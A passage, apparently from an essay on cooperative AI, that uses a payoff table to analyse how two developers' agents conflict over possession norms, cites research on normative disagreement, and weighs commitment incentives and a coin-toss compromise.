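| Newcomer takes | Holder takes | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both developers do better by agreeing on either rule than by following different ones, but A prefers "holder takes" and B prefers "newcomer takes". If each follows the rule it prefers, their agents fight in three-quarters of their meetings.

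In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Stastny and colleagues argued that learning methods designed to produce cooperation can fail when there are several cooperative outcomes and the agents disagree about which is best. They proposed agents that can follow more than one norm and switch when a partner won't accept the first. They found that this increased cooperation but did not remove the conflict, because an agent that gives way readily is also easier to exploit.

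The table shows the same problem. Once A commits to "holder takes", B gets 1 by accepting that rule and −2.5 by resisting, so it should accept. Likewise, A should accept "newcomer takes" if B commits first. Each developer therefore has a reason to commit its agents to a rule before the other does. Sadab and colleagues' results suggest that training a holder to refuse to give way may not be difficult.

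The developers could compromise if both agents can see a fair random signal, such as a coin toss run by the platform. If the coin decided who takes the prize, each developer would get 2 on average. Developer B would do better than under respect for possession, and A would do worse. A has more to protect, so it may resist the coin toss even though the combined payoff would still be 4.

The conflict depends on how unevenly possession is divided. If each developer's agents hold the resource in half of their meetings, each side averages 2 under either rule, and neither developer has a reason to prefer one. Many agents will also act for customers, who may hold a resource in one encounter and want someone else's in the next. A developer that serves customers on both sides has less to gain from favouring holders than one whose own agents control most of the computing capacity or charging points.
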